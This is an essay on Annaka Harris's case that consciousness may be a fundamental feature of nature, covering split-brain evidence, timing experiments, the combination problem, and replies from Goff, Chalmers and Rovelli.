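# Annaka Harris on panpsychism and consciousness as a fundamental feature of nature

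## The hard problem and Harris's case against emergence, 2019

Annaka Harris is an American science writer who holds that consciousness may be a basic feature of the universe and that scientists have been too quick to treat it as a product of complex brains. She edits and consults for science writers, specialising in neuroscience and physics, according to her author page at Simon & Schuster. Harper published her short book *Conscious: A Brief Guide to the Fundamental Mystery of the Mind* on 4 June 2019.

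Harris uses "consciousness" to mean only felt experience. She takes the definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that a creature is conscious if being that creature feels like something. In his example, finding its way by echoes presumably feels like something to a bat, though no human can say what. A creature can be conscious in this sense without thought, language or self-awareness. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in 2025, Harris gave the example of a worm. She guessed that if a worm has any experience, it may feel pressure, changes of temperature and perhaps hunger, with no idea of itself as a worm.

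The philosopher David Chalmers called the question of why any physical process comes with felt experience the "hard problem". He contrasted it with the "easy problems" of explaining behaviour and working out which brain processes serve which functions, though these are also difficult in practice. A full account of how the eye and brain distinguish red light from green would explain why a driver brakes at a traffic light, but not why seeing red feels like anything to the driver. A computer can also detect light and recognise voices, and Harris assumes in the book, as most people do, that it does so without any experience.

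The usual scientific view, emergence, is that consciousness arises only when non-conscious matter is organised in certain complex ways, as in a brain. Harris told Carroll that she held this view for most of her life. Panpsychism is the family of views on which consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of matter. The British philosopher Philip Goff, its best-known current defender, calls consciousness "a fundamental and ubiquitous feature of reality" (quoted in Tallis, *Galileo's Error by Philip Goff*). "Fundamental" means that nothing more basic produces or explains it. The word panpsychism dates from the sixteenth century and has since been associated with some odd ideas. In passages of *Conscious* reprinted in The Marginalian's *Consciousness and the Nature of the Universe*, Harris warns that the view doesn't support telepathy with houseplants, and that if some version of it is true,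 everything will still look and behave exactly as it does now.

Harris argues against emergence mostly by challenging the intuitions behind it. In an interview with the website Big Think, *The hard problem of consciousness, in 53 minutes*, she asks whether anything we observe from outside a system can prove that it is conscious, and whether consciousness drives behaviour. Nearly everyone wants to answer yes to both, but she thinks those answers are much less certain than they feel. Without them, we lose the main reasons for thinking that only creatures like us have experience, and it becomes natural to ask why there should be any line between conscious and non-conscious matter.

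### Experience without a report

Researchers have no instrument that detects experience directly. They rely on what people say they feel, and on behaviour like theirs. Harris points to cases in which people have experiences but do not report them. She reasons that if this can happen in humans, the lack of a report from a worm, a plant or a kidney is very weak evidence that nothing is felt there.

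Two of her cases are medical and hard to dispute. In locked-in syndrome, a stroke or other brain injury leaves a person awake and thinking but almost or entirely unable to move. Jean-Dominique Bauby, who wrote for the French magazine *Elle*, could move only his left eyelid. His carers noticed and worked out a code of blinks with him, which he used to compose a memoir, *The Diving-Bell and the Butterfly*, one letter at a time. Awareness under anaesthesia occurs when the paralysing drug works but the drug that should make the patient unconscious does not. The patient feels the operation but cannot signal it, and many are left with severe post-traumatic stress.

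So a person can have a full human experience while showing no behaviour at all. But we know about Bauby because he eventually reported his experience, and about the surgical patients because they woke up and told someone. Their brains were also, in the respects that seem to matter, the same kind of brain that produces reports every day, so we need to assume little to infer that a paralysed person has experience as a talking one does. No kidney, or anything like one, has ever reported an experience, so an argument that kidneys are conscious has to rest on something other than Bauby's case.

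Harris told Carroll that her own intuitions began to weaken with a third case, the split-brain patient. Surgeons used to treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, so that a seizure could not spread between them. After the operation, patients seemed much the same in conversation, but some had hands that worked against each other. Harris describes in the book how one hand would button a shirt while the other unbuttoned it. Laboratory tests revealed further effects by exploiting how the brain is wired. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand, while speech in most people depends on the left hemisphere.

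*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a recorded demonstration in which the word "Texas" appeared in the left half of the visual field of a patient known as Joe. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, but his spoken commentary showed no understanding of why. Similarly, patients could easily name an object shown on the right. When it was shown on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but then picked it out correctly from an array with the left hand. In another session with Joe, the experimenters flashed a digit on the left and had him guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he arrived at the right number.

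Harris reads these results as evidence of two islands of consciousness in one skull, one of which cannot speak. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* also states, without qualification, that each hemisphere can have conscious experience independently. This supports her argument because it suggests that a second mind may exist in the same head as the one that speaks, and that a conversation with the patient would never reveal it. In a 2025 article, *Annaka Harris: Consciousness is fundamental*, she treats the matter as settled. Harris writes that a patient called Julie will give the impression that she experiences none of the input to her right hemisphere, which "we now know is not the case".

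The evidence does not support a claim that strong. De Haan and his eleven co-authors, who include long-standing opponents in the dispute, collected results that are hard to reconcile with two separate minds. Split-brain patients can report, by speech or with either hand, whether and where a flash appeared anywhere in the visual field. When the early patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify or name what was there. Most patients still fail to compare two shapes shown on opposite sides, but they can judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, and they see motion when one dot replaces another across the midline. One patient's performance depended on which side the picture appeared on, but not on whether he answered by voice, left hand or right hand. Outside the laboratory, the patients report feeling unchanged.

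Several mechanisms could explain this remaining unity. Surgery spares many connections deeper in the brain, each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and after years of practice one half may pick up tiny cues from the other, such as eye movements. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot settle the question that concerns Harris, whether there are two conscious agents or one. There may be two agents coordinating, or a single agent whose perceptions are not integrated, like someone watching a film with the sound out of sync. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of the patient DDC, leans towards one agent. DDC was very poor at matching two stimuli across the midline, though he felt confident he was doing well, but he could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to go slowly and deliberately. The study interprets this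 as a split in automatic processing but not in conscious processing.

Harris therefore wants the split-brain cases to establish a fact, but they establish only a possibility. Locked-in patients and anaesthesia still support her basic point that the absence of a report doesn't prove the absence of experience, though it doesn't prove that experience is present either. Someone who accepts everything Harris says about reports should answer "I don't know" when asked about the kidney. A person who thinks experience starts with brains can give the same answer, so the doubt leaves panpsychism possible but doesn't make it more probable.

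Researchers can learn somewhat more without reports than the argument suggests. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect part of a diseased brain from the rest and leave it in place, alive but unable to communicate. Allison Parshall reported in Scientific American in January 2026 that investigators who studied such tissue concluded it probably sinks into a strange form of deep sleep. They were judging experience in something that will never report it. Harris could answer that researchers learned what deep sleep means for experience from people who woke up and either described it or had nothing to describe. *What we (can) know about consciousness* (2025), a viewpoint article in a science journal, supports her on this point, holding that researchers can reliably study the felt side of consciousness only in humans who can report on it.

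### Experience that arrives late

A believer in emergence might reply that we have a better reason than reports for placing consciousness in animals. Fear gets an animal away from a bear and pain teaches it to avoid fire, so evolution had something to select. Harris answers that the feeling comes too late to do this. By the time a hiker is aware of the bear, or of being afraid, the brain has processed the sight and the body has begun to respond. Many people notice in an emergency that they are already running before they know what they are running from. Consciousness, she writes in the book, seems to be "along for the ride". She makes an exception for talk about consciousness itself, since it is hard to see why anyone would puzzle over experience without having any.

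She also draws support from how the brain assembles the present moment. When a tennis ball hits a racket, the light, the sound and the jolt in the hand reach the brain at different times and take different amounts of time to process, yet the player experiences them as a single event. Neuroscientists call this binding, and it introduces a small delay.

To show how far binding can mislead, Harris told Carroll about an experiment by the neuroscientist David Eagleman. As she remembered it, people pressed a button that made a beep, the experimenters gradually lengthened the pause between the two, and when they suddenly removed the pause, the beep seemed to come before the press. *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation* (Stetson, Cui and colleagues, 2006), on which Eagleman was senior author, instead describes a flash on a screen and a fixed delay. Participants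 pressed a key when they saw a cue, a flash appeared shortly before or after the press, and they said which had come first. Each block had 100 trials. In 60 trials of the baseline block, the flash came 35 milliseconds after the press, the shortest delay the computer could manage. In 60 trials of the other block, it came 135 milliseconds after. In the remaining 40 trials of each block, the flash came at varying times around the press, and participants' answers on these trials showed whether their perception had shifted.

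The point at which a person was equally likely to answer "before" or "after" shifted in 24 of 25 participants, by 44 milliseconds on average. A flash inside that window now usually seemed to precede the keypress, whereas in the baseline block participants would usually have placed it after. The effect depended on the participant's own action. When the key rose and tapped the participant's finger instead, the shift was only 16 milliseconds and not statistically reliable. The team also found no reliable shift with delays of a quarter of a second or more. Harris's beep is close to accurate, because a 2009 follow-up, *Effect before Cause*, produced the same reversal with clicks.

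This striking result concerns the order in which things seem to happen. It does not bear directly on whether experience causes behaviour, because the experiment does not compare behaviour with experience against behaviour without it. Stetson and colleagues explain the shift as a way to keep judgements of cause and effect accurate as the body's delays change, since people expect their own actions to have immediate results. The experiment shows that felt time is a reconstruction, though it can still be useful to the creature that has it.

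A study by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, which Harris also describes in *Conscious*, is more relevant. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters moved a cursor together over a screen of small pictures. On some trials, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. If the participant heard the object's name through headphones about a second before the stop, they reported having stopped there on purpose. So the sense of having willed something can be wrong, but like eyesight, it may still be reliable when no one has rigged the situation.

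The bear example covers only the first instant of a reaction, but most of what we credit to fear takes longer, such as staying out of sight, turning back, or choosing another valley next year. The blogger Mike Smith bases an account of feeling on roughly this longer period in *Reducing felt experience requires not preemptively dismissing the solutions*, a reply to Harris posted on SelfAwarePatterns in March 2025. He argues that an animal gives no evidence of fear if it always runs from a predator, but does if it sometimes holds its ground because there is food nearby and the risk seems worth it. For Smith, a feeling is the animal's perception of its own impulse, which it uses to decide whether to indulge or override that impulse. If he is right, the feeling should come after the impulse, and fear can still be useful as long as it arrives in time for the animal to hold back.

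Smith objects that Harris sets thought aside at the start by defining consciousness as bare experience, and then finds that what remains looks simple and inexplicable. A commenter on his post made the obvious reply that we can imagine a system that interrupts its own instincts without feeling anything. Smith asked what one would have to add to the perception of an urge to flee, resisted with great effort, to call it fear. The exchange got no further, and I doubt that any timing experiment would have helped.

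### Where to draw the line

Harris asks where experience would begin if it emerged at some level of complexity. In a passage reproduced in Sloww's *Mystery of the Mind*, a digest of the book, she asks the reader to picture a human blastocyst, an embryo a few days old with about two hundred cells. Presumably it feels like nothing to be one. The cells multiply, and some months later a baby in the womb recognises its mother's voice and hears it as a sound. If so, a first experience must have occurred somewhere in between. However faint it was, there was no experience a moment earlier, and no new kind of ingredient entered the embryo at that moment. The same difficulty arises when we look for the starting point among species, from bacteria to worms to mice. Since every candidate looks arbitrary, Harris suggests that we consider not drawing a line at all.

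Harris also appeals to simplicity. In her Nautilus essay *Consciousness Isn't Self-Centered* (2020), she cites the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, who objected to the "strong emergence" of consciousness, in which a wholly new property appears that nobody could derive from the parts, even in principle. Haldane wrote that science has always tried "to explain the complex in terms of the simple". He expected that if the scientific outlook was correct, we would find at least rudimentary signs of consciousness throughout the universe.

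Kevin Mitchell, who works on genetics and neuroscience, tests this kind of reasoning by replacing consciousness with life. He was writing against Goff, in a passage that the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes on his blog Why Evolution Is True, but the test applies to Harris as well. The argument becomes that we do not understand the intrinsic nature of matter and some matter is alive, so the simplest conclusion is that all matter is slightly alive. Nobody accepts that. The boundary of life is fuzzy in places, but a living animal is plainly different from a dead one because of how its parts are organised and what they are doing. Mitchell thinks consciousness is also a property of processes, not of the matter that undergoes them.

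The parallel shows that our failure to find the line does not by itself imply that experience goes all the way down. Appealing to simplicity does not rescue the inference, because Haldane's rule favours explaining complex things by simple ones, and attributing experience to the electron leaves experience itself unexplained. Harris does have a reply, based on the hard problem. Life consists of things organisms do, such as growing, repairing themselves and reproducing. A virus can do some of these and not others, so "half alive" makes sense. It is much less clear what half an experience would be, since even a dim feeling is a feeling. Anyone who defends emergence has to either make sense of experience fading to zero by degrees or say that it switches on at a definite point, and Harris's blastocyst example makes both options hard to accept. The real disagreement is over whether this difficulty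 reflects something about nature or only the limits of our imagination, and Smith and Mitchell would say the second.

Goff has conceded that brain research will not settle the question. In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), a blog post answering Mitchell and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, he points out that philosophers of different schools can accept the same data. Materialists think brain states constitute conscious states, dualists think brain states cause conscious states, and panpsychists think consciousness is the intrinsic nature of brain states. Choosing among these views means weighing their simplicity and explanatory power, and Mitchell's objection applies to that comparison.

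In the Nautilus essay, published on 26 February 2020, Harris described her sense of the right answer as "split between a brain-based explanation and a panpsychic one". She proposed a way around what she saw as the main obstacle to panpsychism, the combination problem, which is the question of how the simple experiences of small parts could make up one experience such as a person's. She thought panpsychism belonged among the possible solutions and could not be easily dismissed, but she was not convinced that it was correct. This was more guarded than her 2025 description of *Conscious*, which she said had made the case that the emergence of consciousness from complex brain processing is "likely false".

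## The combination problem and consciousness without subjects, 2020 to 2021

The American psychologist William James described the combination problem in 1890, before it had that name. He argued that if a hundred feelings were packed together as closely as possible, each would stay what it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless". If a further feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a new fact that nobody could deduce from the original hundred. James also imagined twelve men who each know one word of a twelve-word sentence. However the men are arranged, and however hard each thinks about his own word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

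Panpsychists need to solve the combination problem because they attribute experience to very small things, while a person's experience seems to be one large thing. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers divides the problem by three features of any human experience: someone has it, it has particular qualities, and it has a structure. He insists that a solution must cover all three and notes that most proposals address only one.

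### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers mainly targets constitutive panpsychism. On this view, a person's experience consists entirely of the experiences of tiny parts and the physical arrangement of those parts, roughly as a house consists of bricks in the right arrangement.

Small subjects of experience do not seem to add up to a larger one. For any group of subjects, whatever their experiences, we can conceive of exactly those subjects existing and no others. If what we can conceive of is possible, then the small subjects do not guarantee a large one, and constitutive panpsychism is false. A panpsychist could deny that conceiving of something shows it to be possible, but many panpsychists rely on that step to reject materialism. They say we can conceive of a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, so the physical facts do not guarantee experience. Chalmers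 thinks they are badly placed to refuse the step when it counts against their own view. Their opponents can describe a panpsychist zombie, in which every particle has experience but the person as a whole has none.

In *Are composite subjects possible?*, Siddharth (2024) traces the force of this argument to two intuitions. A subject seems to be a real unit, unlike a nation or a club, which is one thing partly by convention. A subject's experiences also seem private, in that no one else can have the same instance of red that a person is having. If a neuron's experience is private to the neuron, it cannot also be part of a person's. Siddharth admits that neither intuition has a rigorous defence, but they come from the only subjects we know directly, and Siddharth puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects them.

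The qualities of experience raise a different difficulty, which Chalmers calls the palette problem. Physics has a short list of basic properties, such as mass and charge. On the version of panpsychism he takes most seriously, named after Bertrand Russell, each of these properties is a kind of experience in its inner nature. That gives only a handful of basic qualities, yet people experience a vast range of colours, sounds, smells and tastes. Mixing might help, since someone aware of red and white at the same spot is plausibly aware of pink, but red in one place and white in another do not make pink anywhere. A panpsychist could propose many more basic qualities, but most of them would then play no role in physics.

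If experience took its structure from the matter underneath, it should resemble the physical structure of the brain. But a person looking at a landscape experiences a wide field of coloured shapes. Parts of the brain do contain maps of the visual field, but Chalmers judges their physical structure too different from that of the experience. He regards this mismatch as one of the more powerful arguments against the view. He thinks the best hope is that experience follows the structure of the information in the brain, which does correspond to what the person sees, but he cannot explain why basic experiences would combine to match that structure.

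### Taking out the subject

In the Nautilus essay, Harris questions the idea of a subject by separating two meanings of "self". The autobiographical self is the story of who someone is, which in her case includes her name, her two daughters and her skill at swimming. Amnesia could erase that story, but an amnesiac who says "I don't know who I am" still feels like an "I", a single entity with a precise location that has experiences. Harris holds that this deeper self is an illusion, and that the "subject" philosophers speak of is the same illusion in its most basic form. She would rather ask what content is present at a particular location in spacetime, given the matter there.

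She then suggests thinking of consciousness as a continuous field that is everywhere, like spacetime. Nobody asks how small pieces of spacetime join to make a bigger one. Matter would affect what the field contains, much as mass affects the shape of spacetime, so a brain would give rise to rich content where it is and a few atoms would give rise to very little. In her words, "Under this view, content is divisible, but consciousness isn't." When atoms form a brain, their content combines along with the matter, but consciousness has no parts that need joining.

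Harris made the same case to academic readers in *A Solution to the Combination Problem and the Future of Panpsychism* (Journal of Consciousness Studies, 2021). She concluded that the combination problem does not arise if the notion of a subject is superfluous and consciousness is a pervasive field. She described panpsychism as "a valid category of possible resolutions" to the hard problem, so she was more confident that panpsychism could overcome the combination problem than that it was true. She later gave her point about subjects as the main difference between her view and both panpsychism and idealism, as quoted in Mind Matters (2025).

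Chalmers mentions that Ernst Mach, Bertrand Russell and James himself, in his later work, all at least entertained the idea of doing without subjects, as Harris does. "Subject" can mean a lasting inner owner of experiences, and Harris's examples count against there being one. She notes that people may feel they are someone else in dreams, and that during her pregnancies she had sensations and cravings so new to her that she did not feel like herself. But "subject" can also mean whatever has an experience, for as long as the experience lasts. James's argument needs only this second meaning, because his hundred feelings would still be separate if each lasted a second and belonged to no lasting self. Harris's own definition of consciousness, that being a given system feels like something, already requires us to distinguish one system from another.

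### Two brains joined together

Harris tests her idea on a thought experiment that she discussed with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, in which surgeons connect her brain to his as fully as the two halves of one brain are connected. She takes the split-brain cases to show that the contents of consciousness can separate, and asks whether joining two brains would create a new "Christof-Annaka" mind. Even if it would, she sees no combination problem. Each of them might feel their own experience gradually expand to include all of the other's. She compares this to opening one's eyes, which adds trees and sky to one's experience.

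Suppose Harris sees something red while Koch hears a tone, and their brains are then linked. Before the link, no single experience contains both the red and the tone. Afterwards, one experience does, much as someone at a concert sees the stage and hears the music together. On Harris's account, the field of consciousness was present in both heads throughout, and the content of experience changed when the link rearranged the matter.

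This does remove one puzzle. Anyone who believes in permanent subjects has to say whether the new experience belongs to Harris, Koch, both, or a third person who began to exist during the operation. Harris can say there is nothing left to decide once we have described the contents and how they changed.

The continuous field does not explain why the red and the tone are now part of one experience. Both were in the field before the operation, when no experience included both, so sharing the field cannot be enough. If it were, everything felt anywhere in the universe would belong to a single experience. The link must make the difference, and we would need to know which feature of it does. Two people in conversation affect each other's brains through light and sound, yet their experiences stay separate. Harris suggests that content may sometimes extend over "large, intricately connected regions"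 and sometimes stay within very small ones, but she gives no rule for how much connection it takes, or what kind. The field gives her no advantage on this question, because a scientist who thinks that brains produce consciousness needs the same rule and would look for it in the same wiring.

Her phrase about the content "at a given location" leaves out a related difficulty. The experience of red with the tone depends on both brains, so it is not in either skull alone. To find the content at a location, we first have to know whether the region to consider is as large as a neuron, a hemisphere, one brain or the linked pair. Chalmers includes this difficulty in the combination problem and calls it the boundary problem, the question of why an experience has the limits it has.

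Harris also wonders whether a much dimmer experience of each neuron might exist alongside the experience of "me". If smaller experiences continue inside larger ones, after the link there could be an experience of red alone, one of the tone alone and one of both. The last would be James's further feeling again, described without mentioning a self. Chalmers anticipated the denial of subjects. He argues that someone who denies them will presumably still accept that experiences come in bundles or streams, and will have to explain how several streams could make up a new one. He doubts that this is much easier than the original problem.

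Starting from the whole field does not avoid the problem either. Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious and that human minds depend on its consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* reports that they face what Miri Albahari calls the "decombination problem", because we can conceive of a conscious universe with no smaller conscious beings in it. Harris does not say that the universe is a subject, but she too has to explain how one undivided consciousness comes to have contents that are closed off from each other.

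### Qualities, structure and the missing equations

Harris says much less about the other parts of Chalmers's problem. On qualities, she compares feeling to chemistry. Atoms arranged as a leaf have the properties of a leaf, and the same atoms rearranged into water molecules would have the properties of water. Likewise, she writes, molecules feel one way in one configuration and another way in another. Chemists can explain many properties of water from the behaviour of its molecules, but nobody can work out from an arrangement of molecules that it should feel like red rather than like a tone. Harris does avoid the narrowest form of the palette problem, because she never ties each basic physical property to a single quality. She can allow the field as many qualities as people experience, but she has no account of why a particular arrangement has the quality it does.

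On structure, Harris writes that experiences like ours would still require information "in a complex and integrated form". This is similar to Chalmers's suggestion about information, but she does not develop it, so his objection remains unanswered.

The comparison with spacetime might seem to promise an account of how matter determines content. In general relativity, that kind of connection is an equation. Leaving out the cosmological constant, Einstein's field equation is

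G<sub>μν</sub> = (8πG/c⁴) T<sub>μν</sub>

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side describes the energy and momentum of the matter in it, with G for the gravitational constant and c for the speed of light. Physicists can use the Sun's mass to calculate how far it bends passing starlight. Harris has no quantity for content and no equation linking it to matter. She leaves the question of how content depends on the configuration of matter to future work. She also says we are so far from a working theory that it is premature to call the idea an "ism", though she offers "intrinsic field theory" as a possible name.

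Gravity also works in both directions, as Harris points out: matter curves spacetime, and the curvature determines how matter moves. She says that matter shapes the content of consciousness and that the field gives matter a felt character, but she does not say that this character changes how anything moves. Such an effect would give physicists something to look for and would contradict her assurance in *Conscious* that everything would behave as it does now. The remaining similarities are that the field is everywhere and that matter affects it.

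### Goff's reply

Harris's paper appeared in a collection of responses to Philip Goff's work, which Goff edited. He replied to the contributors in *Putting Consciousness First* (Goff 2021), where he called Harris's solution "intriguing" but was not yet convinced that it dealt with every part of the problem. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia briefly summarises the exchange, but Goff co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent verdict.

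Goff assumes that on Harris's view there is experience both in the particles of a brain and in the brain as a whole. He asks whether the consciousness of the particles can explain the brain's consciousness, as chemists explain why water is liquid. If Harris says yes, she has to give that explanation, and so faces the combination problem again. If she says no, the brain's consciousness is something extra. If physics at the level of particles can also account for everything a body does, as several of Goff's contributors believe, then this extra consciousness has no effect on behaviour, and the ideas Goff had while writing his reply did not affect which words he typed. Philosophers call this epiphenomenalism. The objection does not depend on a self, and Goff adds in a note that he means only a certain form of experience.

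Harris may find the second option easier to accept than Goff does, since she already suspects that consciousness is mostly "along for the ride". But she makes an exception for talk about consciousness, which includes her essay and her paper. If the experience of a whole brain has no effects, it did not lead her to write them, and she would have to give up the exception or answer yes to Goff's question. Harris replied to Goff's own theory in an earlier draft of her paper, but not in the final version. Goff says that, as editor, he advised her to use her limited space to set out her own position.

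Goff calls that theory hybrid panpsychism. He keeps subjects but separates them sharply from their experiences. Subjects are something new that nobody could derive from the particles, but their experiences come from consciousness at the level of physics and take their causal power from it. When the brains are linked, a new subject might therefore appear, with experiences drawn from what was already there. Goff would still need a law for when a new subject appears, so the question about the link remains open. But he does offer an account of how a person's experience could affect their actions, which Harris does not.

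### Bonded subjects and unfelt qualities

Goff had earlier proposed a different answer that bears more closely on what Harris leaves out. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, he suggests that a relation called "phenomenal bonding" holds between some small subjects and makes them into a larger one. Physics describes how spatially related things behave, but not what spatial relations are in themselves, so bonding could be the inner nature of one of those relations. Goff concedes that we have no positive idea of what bonding is. Barry Dainton and Gregory Miller think we do. They identify it with co-consciousness, the relation between two experiences that someone has together, which anyone can notice by attending to a sight and a sound at once.

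Harris could borrow this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is perhaps more natural to say that experiences are co-conscious because they belong to one subject, but it is not obviously incoherent to say that they belong to one subject because they are co-conscious. If the latter is right, co-consciousness does not presuppose a self, and she could say that the link makes the red and the tone co-conscious. But she would then face a dilemma that Chalmers raises for all such views. Suppose that whenever one experience is co-conscious with a second, and the second with a third, the first is co-conscious with the third. Then if bonding follows the spatial or causal relations that connect everything, the whole universe becomes one giant subject. If co-consciousness does not carry over in this way, there will be far too many small, overlapping subjects, and it is hard to see how a human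 being would be one of them. Harris says that contents might overlap, so she may be willing to accept the second result, but she would still have to explain why a person's experience is as unified as it seems.

Sam Coleman defends panqualityism, another view on which basic matter contains no subjects. It holds that the inner nature of matter consists of qualities, such as redness, that can exist without anything being aware of them. A subject exists only where a system such as a brain becomes aware of some of these qualities, and Coleman explains this awareness by the system's functions. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, he argues that views of this type are in a much stronger position than panpsychism, which has the special difficulty of combining subjects. Harris, by contrast, thinks that content is felt wherever it exists.

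Because of this difference, Coleman can offer an explanation of the linked brains that Harris cannot. He can say that before the operation two separate systems each had access to one quality, and that afterwards a single system had access to both. Chalmers objects that a system could conceivably carry out all the right functions without being aware of anything, so Coleman still faces the hard problem of explaining how awareness begins. Harris does not have to explain this, because on her view awareness was there all along, but for the same reason she cannot use its beginning to explain why one experience includes both the red and the tone and another does not.

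### Whether combination is possible at all

Philosophers still disagree about whether subjects can combine even in principle. Siddharth criticises defenders of bonding for asking which relation would join subjects before they have shown that a subject made of other subjects is possible. To show that, they would have to explain how a subject, as we know subjects from our own case, could lack unity and privacy, rather than just identify and dismiss the intuitions about these features. Harris would say that she does not need composite subjects because there are no subjects of any size. But she too dismisses an intuition as an illusion, and she says little about what an experience without a subject would be.

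Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, go further and argue that small experiences cannot combine into a person's experience. They conclude that constitutive panpsychism built up from tiny parts is "a blind alley". Wang and Yang (2025), in *Is the Combination of Micro-Subjects Impossible?*, explain the reasoning. On this argument, an experience is defined by the whole set of qualities that a subject feels, so adding a quality makes it a different experience. An experience of red alone therefore cannot survive inside an experience of red with a tone. This contradicts the claim that the larger experience consists of the smaller one, which requires the smaller one to survive.

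Wang and Yang reply that the contradiction depends on poor analogies. We assume that subjects survive combination because hydrogen and oxygen atoms survive in water, and that points of view exclude one another because we picture them as regions of space. Subjects may combine in some other way, and the smaller ones may lose their identity. This avoids the contradiction but has serious drawbacks. Chalmers had already considered the idea that small subjects merge and disappear, and he pointed out that the larger subject then replaces them rather than consisting of them. Panpsychists also need a law of nature that determines when this happens.

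Shani and Williams's argument is about experiences and their qualities, so it also applies to Harris's claim that content combines. She has to answer it if the red and the tone continue as separate experiences within the joint one. Her comparison with opening one's eyes suggests instead that new content replaces the old. In that case nothing combines, but nobody could derive the new content from the old unless Harris can supply a rule. She had quoted Haldane against the "strong emergence" of consciousness from brains, and the same objection would apply to the content of her field.

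## Physics and the charge that the idea cannot be tested, 2021 to 2025

After finishing *Conscious*, Harris began recording conversations with scientists and philosophers, at first for a film that a producer friend had proposed. The recordings became *Lights On*, an audio documentary of about eleven hours in ten chapters, released on 18 March 2025. According to The Marginalian's *Lights On* (2025), she drew on more than thirty hours of interviews with physicists. She went to physicists because, if experience extends beyond living things, neuroscientists alone cannot answer questions about it.

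Harris also presented her ideas to an academic audience in September 2023, at a two-day workshop that Goff and the philosopher Andrei Buckareff held at Marist College in Poughkeepsie, New York. The programme, Marist College's *Consciousness as Fundamental* (2023), opens with Harris's talk "Is Consciousness Fundamental?", with Goff as respondent. Carroll debated Goff in public that evening, and the physicist Lee Smolin spoke the next day. One of Harris's slides showed the word "panpsychism" crossed out. She told Carroll afterwards that she was sure she hadn't convinced a single philosopher in the room.

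### What Harris held in 2025

In 2020, Harris pictured consciousness as a field whose content depends on the matter present, but by 2025 she was suggesting that matter itself is experience. In passages of her April 2025 article that the forum SciVillage (2025) reposted, she supposes that felt experience is "the intrinsic nature of everything in the universe". Physicists would then describe the structure of experience, meaning which experiences arise and how they affect one another. A table would be how a great many other experiences appear to someone looking at it. Harris thinks these experiences are fleeting, and that memory joins some of them into what we call a self.

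The reasoning behind this is common among panpsychists. Goff and Moran explain in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* that physics describes what matter does but leaves open what it is. Mass, for example, is the tendency to resist acceleration and attract other masses. Panpsychists propose that what resists and attracts is, in itself, a simple form of consciousness.

Harris nevertheless told Carroll, "I'm not a panpsychist." She dislikes the word because it sounds New Age, and she still thinks it's too early for an "-ism". She also thinks that panpsychism and idealism developed before anyone understood much about the universe, and that their followers tend to reach conclusions that don't sound scientific. But she isn't really opposed to panpsychism, and she admits that her view overlaps with both schools and may technically belong to them.

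Idealism is the view that reality fundamentally consists of mind or experience. According to Goff and Moran, panpsychists hold that the physical world is fundamental and consists of consciousness, while idealists think a more basic mental reality underlies it. Harris's article fits both descriptions. She sounds like a panpsychist when she calls experience the intrinsic nature of matter, and more like an idealist when she writes that only experiences exist and that everything we perceive "out there" represents other experiences. Her denial that there are subjects separates her from most panpsychists and idealists, but giving up the label otherwise changes her view very little.

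Harris described her confidence in the idea to Carroll in two different ways within seven minutes. Asked for her best argument, she said, "I haven't become convinced that consciousness is fundamental." She said she had only become convinced that our intuitions about what consciousness is and does come from illusions. Carroll then asked how she got from there to consciousness being fundamental. Harris answered that she ran into paradoxes wherever she tried to place its emergence, and "became convinced that the most rational answer was all the way down". She added that she might be wrong, and that she had called Carroll for the documentary partly because she hoped he would talk her out of it.

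The two statements are compatible, since someone can think an answer is the best available without quite believing it. According to the summary of the documentary's ninth chapter, *Consciousness as Fundamental*, she also thinks consciousness is "more likely" fundamental than emergent. She was split between the two explanations in 2020 and had moved toward the first by 2025, though not as far as the title of her article, "Consciousness is fundamental", suggests.

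### Relational physics

Harris relies heavily on the Italian physicist Carlo Rovelli, who proposed the relational interpretation of quantum mechanics. In Quanta Magazine's *Carlo Rovelli's Radical Perspective on Reality* (2025), he explains it using velocity. A table has one velocity relative to a person sitting at it and another relative to a passing pigeon, but no "real" velocity besides these. Rovelli holds that every other property of an object, including its location and size, can likewise be defined only in relation to some other system.

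A standard thought experiment shows how far this goes. Suppose a particle's spin can be up or down. Before a measurement, quantum theory describes the particle as a combination of the two, with numbers a and b giving the weight of each:

a |up⟩ + b |down⟩

A physicist in a sealed laboratory measures the spin and finds it up. A colleague outside, who has had no contact with the laboratory, must still describe the particle and the physicist together as

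a |up, physicist sees up⟩ + b |down, physicist sees down⟩

On the relational interpretation, both descriptions are correct. The spin is up relative to the physicist inside and has no definite value relative to the colleague. There is no further fact about what the spin really is.

Harris argues that if everything is experience, nobody could ever have a fully objective view of anything, because an experience can be known only from the inside. The puzzling features of quantum mechanics would then be "the natural outcome" of consciousness being fundamental.

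Rovelli draws a different conclusion from the same physics. He accepts "a very mild form of panpsychism", as quoted in Closer to Truth's *Rovelli's Relational Physics*, because having a perspective is not special to minds. But he sees nothing specifically mental in these perspectives. A stone has one only in the sense that other things have properties relative to it. In the abstract of *Relations and Panpsychism* (2021), he concludes that relational physics "undermines the motivations" for genuine panpsychism.

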